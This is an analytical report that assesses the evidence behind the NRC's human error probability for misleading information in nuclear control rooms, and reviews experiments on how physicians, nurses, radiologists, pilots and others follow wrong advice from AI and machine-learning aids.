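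Xing and colleagues cite an experiment on drivers that can be used to test the two rules. Experienced drivers made errors 12% of the time on a simple task and 25% on a complex one. Inexperienced drivers made errors 21% of the time on the simple task. Adding the effects of complexity and inexperience predicts an error rate of 34% for inexperienced drivers on the complex task, and multiplying them predicts 44%. The actual rate was 32%.

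Xing and colleagues also report an analysis of 23 cases in which researchers varied two factors separately and together. Adding the weights fitted the results better than multiplying them, but it overestimated the combined effect when the weights were large. The weights most relevant to misleading information are among the largest in the method, so adding is probably least accurate for them. The NRC acknowledges that adding is a simplification and that some factors may interact in more complicated ways.

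The NRC later paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research center, to examine the basis for these equations. *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (Baweja, Coles and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier methods and reports interviews with eight developers and researchers. None of the methods discussed with the developers separated base factors from modifying factors in a comparable way. The developers agreed that some factors may matter more than others, but they had not built this into their calculations.

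The developers also had no strong views on adding versus multiplying. They generally said their own methods, which often multiply, followed historical convention. The studies that had tested the question favored adding. However, all but one of the developers believed that the factors influence each other. Baweja and colleagues took this as a reason why multiplying might sometimes be appropriate. They concluded that their findings neither supported the division into base and modifying factors nor ruled it out.

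The division could still be right despite its lack of precedent, since the older methods also had little data behind their choices. But the division has a large effect on how analysts treat misleading information. In HEART, poor or ambiguous feedback raises the error rate for a procedural task from 0.003 to at most 0.012, whereas in IDHEAS-ECA, misleading information sets the rate at 0.3 or more, however simple the task otherwise is.

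Baweja and colleagues recommend collecting more data and running experiments that vary three factors together. Such an experiment could give some crews a false reading, and vary which of those crews have guidance to check it and which are trained to do so. It would test both the 0.3 and the two largest weights in the stuck-gauge example.

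## What evidence lies behind the numbers for misleading information?

IDHEAS-ECA's starting value of 0.3 for misleading information comes from IDHEAS-DATA, a collection of human error rates that NRC staff gathered from nuclear plants, other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgment. One of its 27 tables covers the availability and reliability of information. Sixteen entries in that table concern unreliable information, and five of them are labeled "misleading or wrong". Three of those five come from experiments on pilots using an automated decision aid.

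The NRC's draft report on IDHEAS-DATA, numbered as a 2021 document, lists the entries. It warns that nobody has independently verified them and recommends that analysts check them before use. The warning was justified, because several of the draft's entries on misleading information have a wrong label or a doubtful source. The NRC published the final version, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025), in January 2025 and *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025) that July. The draft's figures predate that verification, so the later documents may have corrected some of them.

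### Operators in simulator training

American reactor operators regularly train in a simulator to requalify. Software called SACADA records how they perform each training task and what made it difficult. As Chang and Franklin (2018) explain in *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates*, the NRC sponsors the software to get data for estimating error probabilities, and plants can also use it to improve their training.

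The NRC took results up to April 2019 and compared diagnosis tasks with and without various problems in the information. A failure here means unsatisfactory performance on the task:

| Problem with the information | Failures with the problem | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 8 of 31 (26%) | 20 of 2,582 (0.8%) |
| Misleading | 3 of 61 (4.9%) | 25 of 2,552 (1.0%) |
| Late | 4 of 89 (4.5%) | 24 of 2,524 (1.0%) |
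| Ambiguous | 9 of 263 (3.4%) | 19 of 2,350 (0.8%) |
| Not specific | 16 of 1,077 (1.5%) | 10 of 1,293 (0.8%) |

In each of the first four rows, the two columns add up to 28 failures in 2,613 tasks. The rows therefore appear to be the same diagnoses sorted in different ways, and a task with misleading information may also have had late or ambiguous information. The NRC notes that other such difficulties could make the rates too high.

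Misleading information made failure about five times as likely, but the estimate is based on three failures in 61 tasks. The exact 95% confidence interval for that failure rate is 0.010 to 0.137, which excludes 0.3. If the true rate were 0.3 and the tasks were independent, there would be about 18 failures in 61 tasks, and the chance of three or fewer would be about one in a million.

This result doesn't refute the 0.3, because the 61 tasks probably include some mild cases. The NRC lists the result under three descriptions: moderately unreliable information that people will probably recognize as such, unreliable information that people don't realize is unreliable, and misleading or wrong information. IDHEAS-ECA assigns 0.05 to the mildest of these, which is almost exactly the simulator crews' error rate. Crews in training also expect something to go wrong, so they may check readings more carefully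 than they would on an ordinary night shift.

The result for missing information fits the method less well. IDHEAS-ECA has a lower maximum for missing information (0.2) than for misleading information (0.3), but crews in the simulator failed five times as often when information was missing as when it was misleading. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap, although the tasks in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

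### Two stuck level readings

The International HRA Empirical Study ran crews through simulated accidents to compare the results with the predictions of HRA methods. One of its scenarios closely resembles the stuck-gauge example.

The plant had lost the feedwater to its three steam generators. One pump in the condensate system was still running, so the crews lowered the pressure in the steam generators to let that pump refill them. But the pump was in poor condition, and the steam generators ran dry before the pressure was low enough. The crews then needed to start feed-and-bleed cooling, in which they inject water and let it out through a relief valve. They were supposed to start it when the level readings for two steam generators fell below 12%.

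Two of the three level readings had stuck, one at 16% and the other at 14%. Only the third could still fall below 12%, so the gauges could never show the condition for starting the cooling. According to the NRC, seven of the ten crews failed to start it when the true levels reached the limit. The other three must have relied on something besides the written condition.

The 95% interval for 7 in 10 is 35% to 93%, so this result also excludes 0.3, but here the whole interval lies above it. The crews were busy lowering the pressure, which may have kept them from looking closely at the levels. A crew that missed the starting point could still have begun later, so 0.7 is not the probability of damaging the core.

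The NRC classifies the case as missing or masked information, which is odd because the two gauges showed believable but false readings. An analyst who followed this classification would use 0.2 instead of 0.3.

Two other simulator results in the draft do involve masking. Nine of ten crews missed a leaking steam generator tube when another tube had ruptured, and four of five missed a small coolant leak during a large one. These resemble the incidents in which a larger disturbance seemed to explain an accurate reading. The studies were small, and researchers had made the scenarios difficult, but failure rates of 90% and 80% suggest that 0.2 is too low for the hardest cases of masking.

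### The expert panel

The closest match to 0.3 is an estimate by experts. For IDHEAS At-Power, the 2017 method, the NRC obtained its error probabilities from a structured panel. Six specialists from the agency and the nuclear industry considered 14 ways in which a licensed crew could fail while using emergency procedures, and estimated the probability of each under different conditions. Five of their estimates bear on unreliable information:

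| Failure | Conditions | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Crew does not use an alternative source of information | The main source is obviously wrong | 0.012 |
| Crew does not use an alternative source of information | The main source is not obviously wrong | 0.32 |
| Crew dismisses critical data | Indications are reliable | 0.0016 |
| Crew dismisses critical data | Indications are unreliable, but the crew has no inappropriate bias | 0.0033 |
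| Crew dismisses critical data | Indications are unreliable and the crew has formed an inappropriate bias | 0.25 |

The draft's main text has 0.32 and 0.012 reversed, which would mean that crews are more easily fooled by an obvious fault. The appendix has them in the right order.

The experts estimated that a false reading was about 27 times more likely to keep a crew from looking elsewhere if nothing about it seemed wrong. Unreliable indications only doubled the estimated probability that a crew would dismiss critical data, but adding a bias raised it by another factor of 76. The panel's reasoning is consistent with the incidents at Three Mile Island and Crystal River, where crews explained away good evidence because they had already settled on a diagnosis.

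The 0.32 fits the stuck pressurizer gauge well. A reading of 55% is not obviously wrong, so catching the error depends on whether the crew looks at the second gauge on the back panel. The 0.32 is also the only entry under "misleading or wrong" for which the NRC lists no other possible contributing factor, such as time pressure. But it is the experts' judgment about what crews would do, and they may have known the same few incidents that first led the NRC to worry about misleading indications.

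### Pilots with a faulty icing aid

Among the entries for unreliable information, the highest rates come from flight simulators. Around 2000, a team at the University of Illinois and Ohio State University was designing a system to help pilots cope with ice on the aircraft. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes the design. In the design, sensors record how the aircraft is flying, and a neural network, a type of machine-learning program, estimates how badly ice has affected it. The system then informs the pilots and can limit what they do with the controls.

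Pilots have few other ways to check for ice. In the team's survey of 386 regional airline pilots, 93% said they relied mainly on looking for it. They can't always see every surface, particularly the tail, and in the dark they may not see the others either.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested how pilots would use such an aid. They divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display showing where the ice was, and one had a command display recommending a response. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a simulator that moved and shook like an aircraft with ice on it. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had ice on the tail and four had no ice. The aid's information was correct 70% of the time.

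The NRC lists two outcomes, stalls and "early buffet", the shaking that warns of a stall:

| Information | Early buffet | Stall |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 20.6% | 30% |
| Aid, correct | 7.9% | 18% |
| Aid, wrong | 73.6% | 89% |

The draft describes the last row as "30% inaccurate" information. The chart that Bragg and colleagues published shows that the aid was wrong on 30% of approaches, and that pilots stalled on 89% of those. A reader could take the draft's wording to mean that they stalled on 89% of all approaches.

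The average over all approaches was much lower. If 30% of the approaches behind these stall rates had wrong information, the overall rate with an aid was 0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%, or about 39%, which is still higher than the 30% for pilots with no aid. At these rates, the aid would have to be right more than about 83% of the time to reduce stalls overall.

The 89% figure is the right kind of number for an HEP because it is the probability of failure given that the information is false. An analyst would still have to estimate separately how often the aid is wrong, as IDHEAS-ECA analysts must for a stuck gauge.

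The draft's main text also wrongly assigns the 7.9% to pilots with only a baseline display and the 20.6% to those with correct information on a status display. The appendix reverses them, which must be right because Sarter and Schroeder found that correct information improved performance. The main text also describes these figures as failures to prevent a stall, while the appendix describes them as early buffet. The distinction is confusing because stalls were more common than early buffet in all three rows, which could not happen if the early buffet figure counted every approach that reached the warning stage.

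The sample was also fairly small. Eighteen pilots with an aid flew a total of 360 approaches, of which at most about 108 had wrong information. Each pilot flew several of these, and a pilot who trusted the aid once would probably trust it again, so the uncertainty is wider than it would be for 108 independent trials.

Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information did the most harm when it came as a command and when the pilots were unfamiliar with the icing condition. They suggested that status displays may be safer unless the aid is perfectly reliable. However, Bragg and colleagues thought a command display might be preferable if the pilot had to act immediately, even at the risk of some wrong responses.

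### A later experiment with the icing aid

The NRC also lists stall rates of 64% for pilots who "did not know of the inaccuracy" and 36% for pilots who were told how it varied. It cites a reference for both rates that it also uses for railroad work and disc brake maintenance, which is almost certainly a mistake. The table lists the 64% twice, once as unreliable information that people are unaware of and once as misleading information, so it has one more entry than the evidence justifies.

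The description matches an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches with an icing aid that used a neural network. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other also saw a continually updated estimate of how far to rely on it. The group with updates had significantly fewer stalls. Its members were also better at judging the aid's accuracy and more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working.

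If this is the source, the phrase "did not know of the inaccuracy" is therefore wrong. Those pilots knew that the aid made mistakes but could not tell which of its outputs were mistaken. Knowing that the aid was generally unreliable was apparently not enough to protect them, much as the warning about the spray valve light did not protect the crew at Crystal River.

The IDHEAS-ECA scale has a value of 0.05 for a source that could be unreliable if the crew will probably recognize this. The icing results suggest that an analyst should choose this value only if the crew can recognize the problem when it occurs, not just because the crew has been told that a gauge or an aid is sometimes wrong. Even the pilots with updates stalled 36% of the time, although time pressure and the difficulty of the task account for some of that.

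The 0.3 is already based partly on evidence about wrong machine advice, which comes from the icing experiments. They show how people respond to such advice but provide little evidence of how often a machine gives it. In the 2001 experiment, for example, the researchers set the aid's accuracy themselves. When Bragg and colleagues tested their neural network on simulated flights, its estimate of icing severity had a large error only about 0.1% of the time, even without one of its most useful sensors. However, they had taken the training examples from the same simulated flights, so real flights could have produced many more errors. Experiments with more recent machine-learning aids also provide better evidence of how people respond to the aids than of how often the aids are wrong.

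### Why the rates run from 0.05 to 0.89

The results differ partly because some of the false information was harder to detect. The simulator training data mix problems that crews would probably notice with others that they would not. In the steam generator scenario, two readings agreed but both were wrong. Difficulty of detection could have a large effect. The experts' two estimates for using another source differ by a factor of 27, and the only stated difference between the two cases is whether the fault is obvious.

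The time available also varied. A pilot on an approach may have only moments to respond to a stall, while a reactor crew can often discuss a reading and send someone to check another gauge. The NRC lists inadequate time as a contributing factor in the icing results but not in the simulator training data, although it says that other factors were present there.

The tasks also differed in difficulty even without false information. Operators in training failed about 1% of their diagnoses when nothing was misleading. Pilots stalled on 18% of their approaches with a correct aid and on 30% with no aid. A high failure rate with wrong information is therefore partly due to the difficulty of the task.

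The relative effects are more alike. Misleading information multiplied failed diagnoses in training by 5.0, and wrong information from the icing aid multiplied stalls by 4.9, compared with correct information from the same aid. This agreement may be a coincidence. With only three failures in training, the true multiple there could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 16, and the multiple for early buffet was 9. Still, the similar multiples raise the possibility that misleading information acts more like a weight than a fixed starting value. Multiplying IDHEAS-ECA's minimum of 0.001 for understanding by 5 would give 0.005, which is a sixtieth of 0.3.

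The NRC defends its choice of starting value by saying that error rates from the same source vary from about 0.001 to nearly 1, so the reliability of information can by itself move an HEP across almost the whole range. None of the correctly cited sources in its table varies that much. The experts' estimates run from 0.0016 to 0.32, and the results of the 2001 icing experiment run from 0.079 to 0.89. The only reference that comes close to the full range is the miscited one, which combines disc brakes with pilots. The variation within each source is still large, so the NRC's conclusion may be right, but this argument for it is weaker than it appears.

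Misleading information can also make people do worse than guessing, which merely poor information should not do. The NRC includes a laboratory study by Albantakis and Deco, in which students chose between two or four alternatives while the researchers made the evidence less and less coherent. Errors rose from almost none to about 40% with two alternatives and 60% with four. Someone who guesses between two alternatives is wrong half the time. False evidence can push the error rate higher than that because it points to a particular wrong answer, as in the 89% of approaches that ended in a stall. This is one reason to expect a higher error rate from a false reading than from a vague one.

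### How the NRC gets from the data to a value

To get a single value from such varied results, the NRC tries to remove the effects of other factors, a step it calls detaching. It starts with any results that involve only one factor and uses them to adjust the rest. At the end, it uses expert judgment, mainly to check the estimate.

The draft's worked example estimates the lowest probability of failing to detect something. Operators in training missed four of 1,872 alarms, a rate of 0.0021. The NRC divided this by a factor of 5 to 10 to account for other difficulties that might have been present, which gave roughly 0.0002 to 0.0004. After similar adjustments to 11 other results, it settled on 0.0001. The factors are judgments, and the example mistakenly gives 0.005 divided by 10 as 0.0002 instead of 0.0005.

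For misleading information, the size of these adjustments would largely determine the answer. Dividing the 89% stall rate by 5 to 10 gives 0.09 to 0.18. But suppose the analyst instead treats wrong information and the ordinary difficulty of the approach as two independent causes of a stall, using the same rule with which IDHEAS-ECA combines its failure modes. If the ordinary difficulty causes a stall 30% of the time, wrong information must cause one 84% of the time to produce a total of 89%:

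1 − (1 − 0.30) × (1 − 0.84) = 0.89

So the same experiment could support any value from 0.09 to 0.84. The factors of 5 to 10 were meant for detection and may not apply here. If they did apply, even the highest observed rate would be below 0.3 after adjustment, so the NRC must have adjusted these data differently or relied more on the experts.

The NRC counts the icing results as the combined effect of failures of understanding and decisionmaking, and IDHEAS-ECA has 0.3 for each. Applying both gives 0.51, which is closer to the pilots' 64% and 89%. An analyst who assigns the 0.3 to only one failure mode, to avoid counting a single mistake twice, will get an HEP well below the rate observed in either icing experiment.

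### How well is 0.3 supported?

The evidence supports 0.3 as a reasonable middle value for false information that a crew has no obvious reason to doubt. The panel gave 0.32 for that situation, and the NRC also lists a rate of 0.37 for physicians who used inaccurate or misleading information to make decisions about drugs. The icing experiments and the stuck steam generator readings show that rates can be much higher when people have little time or are busy with something else.

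However, nobody has measured a rate close to 0.3 in reactor crews. The two nuclear results with observed failures are 0.05 and 0.7, and 0.3 lies outside the 95% interval of each. More data of the same kind would narrow the intervals but would not move the two results closer to each other, because they describe different situations. A single value for all misleading information will be too high for some scenarios and too low for others.

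There is also little evidence on errors of commission. The seven crews with stuck steam generator readings failed to start something, whereas the crew in the stuck-gauge example switches off pumps that are still needed. The NRC says IDHEAS-DATA does not cover errors of commission because the field has not developed far enough. Pilots who followed a wrong command did take a wrong action, but in an aircraft and under severe time pressure. The NRC wants more studies of information reliability with nuclear operators.

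Until those exist, an analyst can see how much the uncertainty matters by repeating the calculation with 0.05 and 0.7. In the stuck-gauge example, the misleading context arises in 0.0006 of small leaks. The contribution to the HEP, before any weights or separate credit for recovery, would range from 0.00003 to 0.00042, with 0.00018 for the standard value. If the plant's managers would make the same decision at both ends of that range, it does not matter much that the evidence for 0.3 is weak. Otherwise, they would learn more about their own crews from a few simulator runs with the gauge stuck at 55% than from the published value.

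## What do people do when a machine-learning aid is wrong?

Many people follow wrong advice from an AI aid, even when they are trained professionals who can see evidence against it. Recent experiments on this mostly involve physicians, nurses and radiologists. No published experiment appears to have given licensed reactor operators deliberately wrong diagnoses from a machine-learning aid.

### Control-room studies

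*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) lists open questions about AI diagnosis in nuclear control rooms, including "Will the operators trust it, even when it fails?" Bye manages the Halden HTO Project, an international research program that runs control-room simulator studies in Norway. The draft program for the project's October 2026 meeting, *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2026* (IFE, 2025), includes simulator studies of peer checking and of how operators perform when they lose an overview display. None of the titles in the program describes a study of deliberately wrong AI advice.

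One talk on that program, from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, is Kang's *A Deliberate Cognitive Friction Framework for AI Overreliance Mitigation in Nuclear MCRs*. Kang warns that operators who accept an AI misdiagnosis could enter the wrong procedure or omit an essential safety action, and proposes controlling when the aid shows its conclusion. Kang describes a design framework and does not report an experiment.

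Researchers have tested AI aids in simulated process plants, but mainly to see whether the aids help. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, had 47 participants deal with faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with an AI recommendation system and some without. They also describe a nuclear study in which 32 graduate students, with backgrounds similar to those of new operators, used an aid to identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. The aid reduced both errors and decision time by 25%. An analyst can't tell from these figures what the students did when the aid was wrong, if it ever was.

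### Average effect, following and catching

The average effect of an aid is the difference in performance, over all cases, between people who have it and people who don't. People's following rate is how often they adopt the aid's advice when it is wrong. Their catch rate is how often they reject wrong advice and reach the right answer. The two rates don't have to add up to 100%, because someone can reject the advice and then make a different mistake.

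An aid can have a good average effect and still be dangerous when it is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that people working alone are right in 80% of cases. With correct advice they are right in 95%, and with wrong advice in 50%. If the aid is right 90% of the time, their overall accuracy is:

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905

The aid raised accuracy by about 10 points, but when it is wrong, the error rate rises from 20% to 50%. A human error probability describes failure in a given context, so an analyst studying wrong advice needs the 50% figure.

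A small average effect is equally hard to interpret. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians with access to GPT-4 to physicians with only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, which summarizes the trial, the 50 physicians had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. This suggests that the physicians with access often failed to get good advice from the model or did not use it. The trial does not show how they would have treated bad advice.

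Counting how often people agree with wrong advice can also exaggerate the aid's influence, because some would have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes a stricter measure from a review by Goddard and colleagues. This measure counts only cases in which wrong advice overturned a person's initially correct judgment.

### Physicians and nurses

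*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Forty-four physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional diagnostic resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

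The physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given a set containing errors scored 73.3%. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the result does not depend on how often ChatGPT-4o made mistakes.

These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because half of the advice in the flawed set was correct. If the physicians did as well on those three cases as the other group did, they must have been right in only about 62% of the cases with wrong advice:

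(90.5% + 61.7%) / 2 = 76.1%

On that assumption, wrong advice raised the error rate from 9.5% to about 38%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest did as well as the group with error-free advice, the error rate for physicians who read wrong advice was about 50%. The trial had no group without the aid, so it can't show how much worse the physicians did than they would have done alone.

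A larger experiment at Ohio State University did include that comparison. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Their 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed 10 past intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. They worked without AI, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with notes marking the relevant data, or with both. They could always see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results.

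When the predictions were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. These percentages are changes in how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases, not error rates. At 100% worse, the ratings no longer separated them at all. Beyond that, participants were more worried about patients who weren't emergencies than about those who were. The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses without AI found easy, and its predictions made the nurses do badly on them too.

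The size of this loss shows that a person and an aid with different weaknesses will not necessarily catch each other's errors. The nurses had the knowledge and the data to correct the algorithm, but they did not reliably recognize when it was wrong.

### Radiologists and the effect of experience

A study by Dratsch and colleagues found some of the highest failure rates. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for suspicious findings, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists could see the mammograms throughout.

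The table converts the reported accuracies into error rates and adds the estimate for the physicians in Pakistan:

| Group | Errors with correct advice | Errors with wrong advice | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 20.3% | 80.2% | 4.0 times |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 18.7% | 75.2% | 4.0 times |
| Very experienced radiologists | 17.7% | 54.5% | 3.1 times |
| AI-trained physicians (estimated) | 9.5% | 38% | 4.0 times |

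More experienced readers did considerably better when the advice was wrong, but even the most experienced gave more wrong answers than right ones. Experience made almost no difference when the advice was right.

The multiples are a little lower than the factor of about 5 for misleading information in reactor operators' training and in the first experiment with the aircraft icing aid. Together, these multiples vary less than the error rates, which range from 38% to 80% in this table alone. The pattern does not hold in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, where wrong feedback reduced accuracy by only 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. The AI performed poorly, and the radiographers trusted it less than the students did. The average effect of the feedback was still positive in both groups.

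People can also interpret the evidence correctly and then follow wrong advice about what to do. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists on breast images with incorrect AI estimates of risk. Their BI-RADS ratings did not become significantly less accurate, but their plans for the patients did. In 19.4% of the cases they had rated correctly, they changed the plan to follow the wrong estimate. They gave a wrong rating but chose the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations.

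In IDHEAS-ECA, this would count as a failure of decisionmaking rather than understanding. An operator might likewise recognize a small leak and still accept a recommendation to stop injection. Asking the crew for a diagnosis would therefore miss some cases where wrong advice had influenced them.

### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. This bias can cause both of the error types used in HRA. An operator makes an error of commission by following a wrong recommendation to stop a pump, and an error of omission by missing a leak that the aid failed to flag. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found that pathologists made errors of omission, missing cancers because of the AI, and that younger pathologists were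 the most vulnerable.

Part of the explanation is that deferring to a good aid usually works. Suppose an operator working alone is right 80% of the time and an aid is right 95% of the time. Their mistakes are independent, and there are only two possible answers, so whenever they disagree, one of them is right. The probability that it is the aid is:

(0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.83

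An operator who always defers to the aid will be right 95% of the time instead of 80%, but will never catch a wrong recommendation. If the aid is right only 60% of the time, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.27 that the aid is right when the two disagree, so the operator should usually keep the original answer.

Checking also takes effort, and with a reliable aid it rarely finds a mistake. If an aid is wrong once in a thousand times, an operator who checks every recommendation will confirm 999 correct ones for each mistake found. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labeled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI favorably. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people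 defer more when an output is harder to verify.

Reluctance to check can't be the whole explanation. Morey, Rayo and Woods think the AI's predictions changed how participants in the nursing experiment assessed the patients. They say the results did not come from a lack of effort or a conscious decision to leave the judgment to the AI. The effect they describe resembles the confirmation bias of the crew at Crystal River. A nurse who has already seen "low risk" may read a rising heart rate as unimportant. If so, telling people to check more carefully would help less than expected, because they would already have the wrong explanation in mind.

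Most of these experiments probably used aids that were wrong much more often than a control-room aid would be. The advice was wrong in half of the cases for one group of physicians and in 30% of the cases in the radiologists' main set. Bye points out that 94% accuracy may be good enough for some applications but falls far short of what nuclear process control requires. People might follow a more reliable aid's rare mistakes more often than the experiments suggest. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of time-critical medical decisions, used an aid with 75% accuracy so that there would be enough wrong recommendations to measure over-reliance, but not so many that participants stopped trusting the aid.

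People also reject correct advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looking for a disease of the esophagus disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. In a simulated chemical plant task described in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, participants thought a highly reliable aid was right only about 75% of the time, and their trust fell after they experienced failures. A measure that makes operators doubt every recommendation could therefore remove much of the aid's benefit.

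### Stated confidence

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a confidence display on 72 physicians with AI training. The physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a numerical rating and traffic-light color for each recommendation. The group with the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

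If the whole gain came from the three cases with wrong advice, the improvement on those cases would be about 15 points, which is substantial. But the display may also have encouraged physicians to accept correct advice, so the overall score does not show how many more errors they caught. It also does not show which of the display's two parts worked, because the researchers tested them together.

Each rating was the average from three language models of different families, so it did not depend on a single model's confidence. That probably helped, because a model may be just as confident as usual when it is wrong. The nurses at Ohio State also saw a percentage with each prediction, but it misled them because it came from the same algorithm that had made the mistake. The ratings in the physicians' trial may also have worked unusually well because the researchers had inserted the errors. The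 three models would be less likely to detect a natural error that they tended to make themselves.

Continual updates on how much to rely on the aid also reduced stalls in the later icing experiment. The two results suggest that information about the current recommendation is more useful than a general accuracy figure. In both, the display reduced the harm even though it was imperfect.

### Explanations and warnings

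Explanations of AI advice have a mixed record. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

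In the nursing experiment, adding notes about the relevant data to a prediction also did not significantly change performance. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that performance collapsed even when the accompanying data did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". Notes shown without a prediction had a similar but weaker effect on the nurses' judgments.

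However, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* found that more detailed explanations helped people diagnose spacecraft faults with an AI, particularly when the diagnosis was uncertain. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It summarizes earlier research as showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. An operator could check an explanation such as "the pressurizer level is above the minimum" against a second gauge in a few seconds, but a list of the 20 readings that most influenced a neural network would be harder to check.

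General warnings often fail to stop people from following wrong machine advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even though they had been warned that the system was unreliable. UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024) reports a similar result from simulated life-or-death decisions. About two-thirds of participants changed their minds when a robot giving random advice disagreed with them, although the researchers had told them it had limited abilities and could be wrong.

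*Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which people classified tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Warnings reduced how much participants adopted the AI's bias. The samples and diseases were fictitious, so participants could not rely on medical knowledge.

A warning about a known weak condition, such as "this aid has not been tested on slow leaks", would be more specific than any of the warnings about general unreliability. Like a confidence display, it would help the crew know when to be suspicious. But it would help only if the crew could recognize the condition. A crew with a stuck level gauge may not know there is a slow leak, and the aid's wrong diagnosis would make the leak harder to discover.

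### Judging before seeing the advice

*Trusting the Tool* also reports that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. An older experiment, *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), suggests possible benefits and limits of this approach. Participants played a spacecraft commander deciding whether to land a probe on Mars. They made their own judgment, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision, with no time limit.

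Ninety people, recruited online, worked with an AI that was always right, and another 90 worked with one that was right 60% of the time. The researchers did not tell participants that the second AI failed in particular weather conditions. Only some participants could see information about the satellites, the weather and the angle of entry before they judged the landing.

People ended up agreeing with the reliable AI about 90% of the time, whether or not they had seen the background information. The information made a significant difference when the unreliable AI was wrong, with average agreement falling toward 40% as participants got more information. Since nobody had warned them, the participants with information may have worked out for themselves when the AI tended to fail.

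The remaining 40% includes mistakes that participants would have made without the AI, so it doesn't measure how many decisions the AI changed. The experiment also can't show the benefit of judging first, because every participant did so. It does show that people who judge first can still agree with a lot of wrong advice, and that they need independent information for their judgment to be useful.

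Judging first also has drawbacks. Participants with the background information reported more effort and mental demand. People who have committed to an answer may also keep it when the advice is right. In the endoscopy study, 9% of the changes of mind were from a correct choice to an incorrect one even though the AI was correct. Still, an aid can help even when its advice is delayed. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion.

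### What carries over to a reactor crew

The tendency to follow wrong advice probably extends to reactor operators. Physicians, nurses, radiologists and pilots all showed it, and in several of the experiments people had evidence that could have exposed the mistake. Professional experience reduced the effect without removing it, and 20 hours of AI training did not prevent it, so a reactor operator's license is unlikely to protect against it completely.

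The error rates are much harder to transfer to operators. The estimated 38% for physicians is close to IDHEAS-ECA's 0.3 for misleading information, but it depends on the difficulty of the six cases and on how many physicians chose to read the advice. The radiologists' 80% would be an equally poor substitute for operator data.

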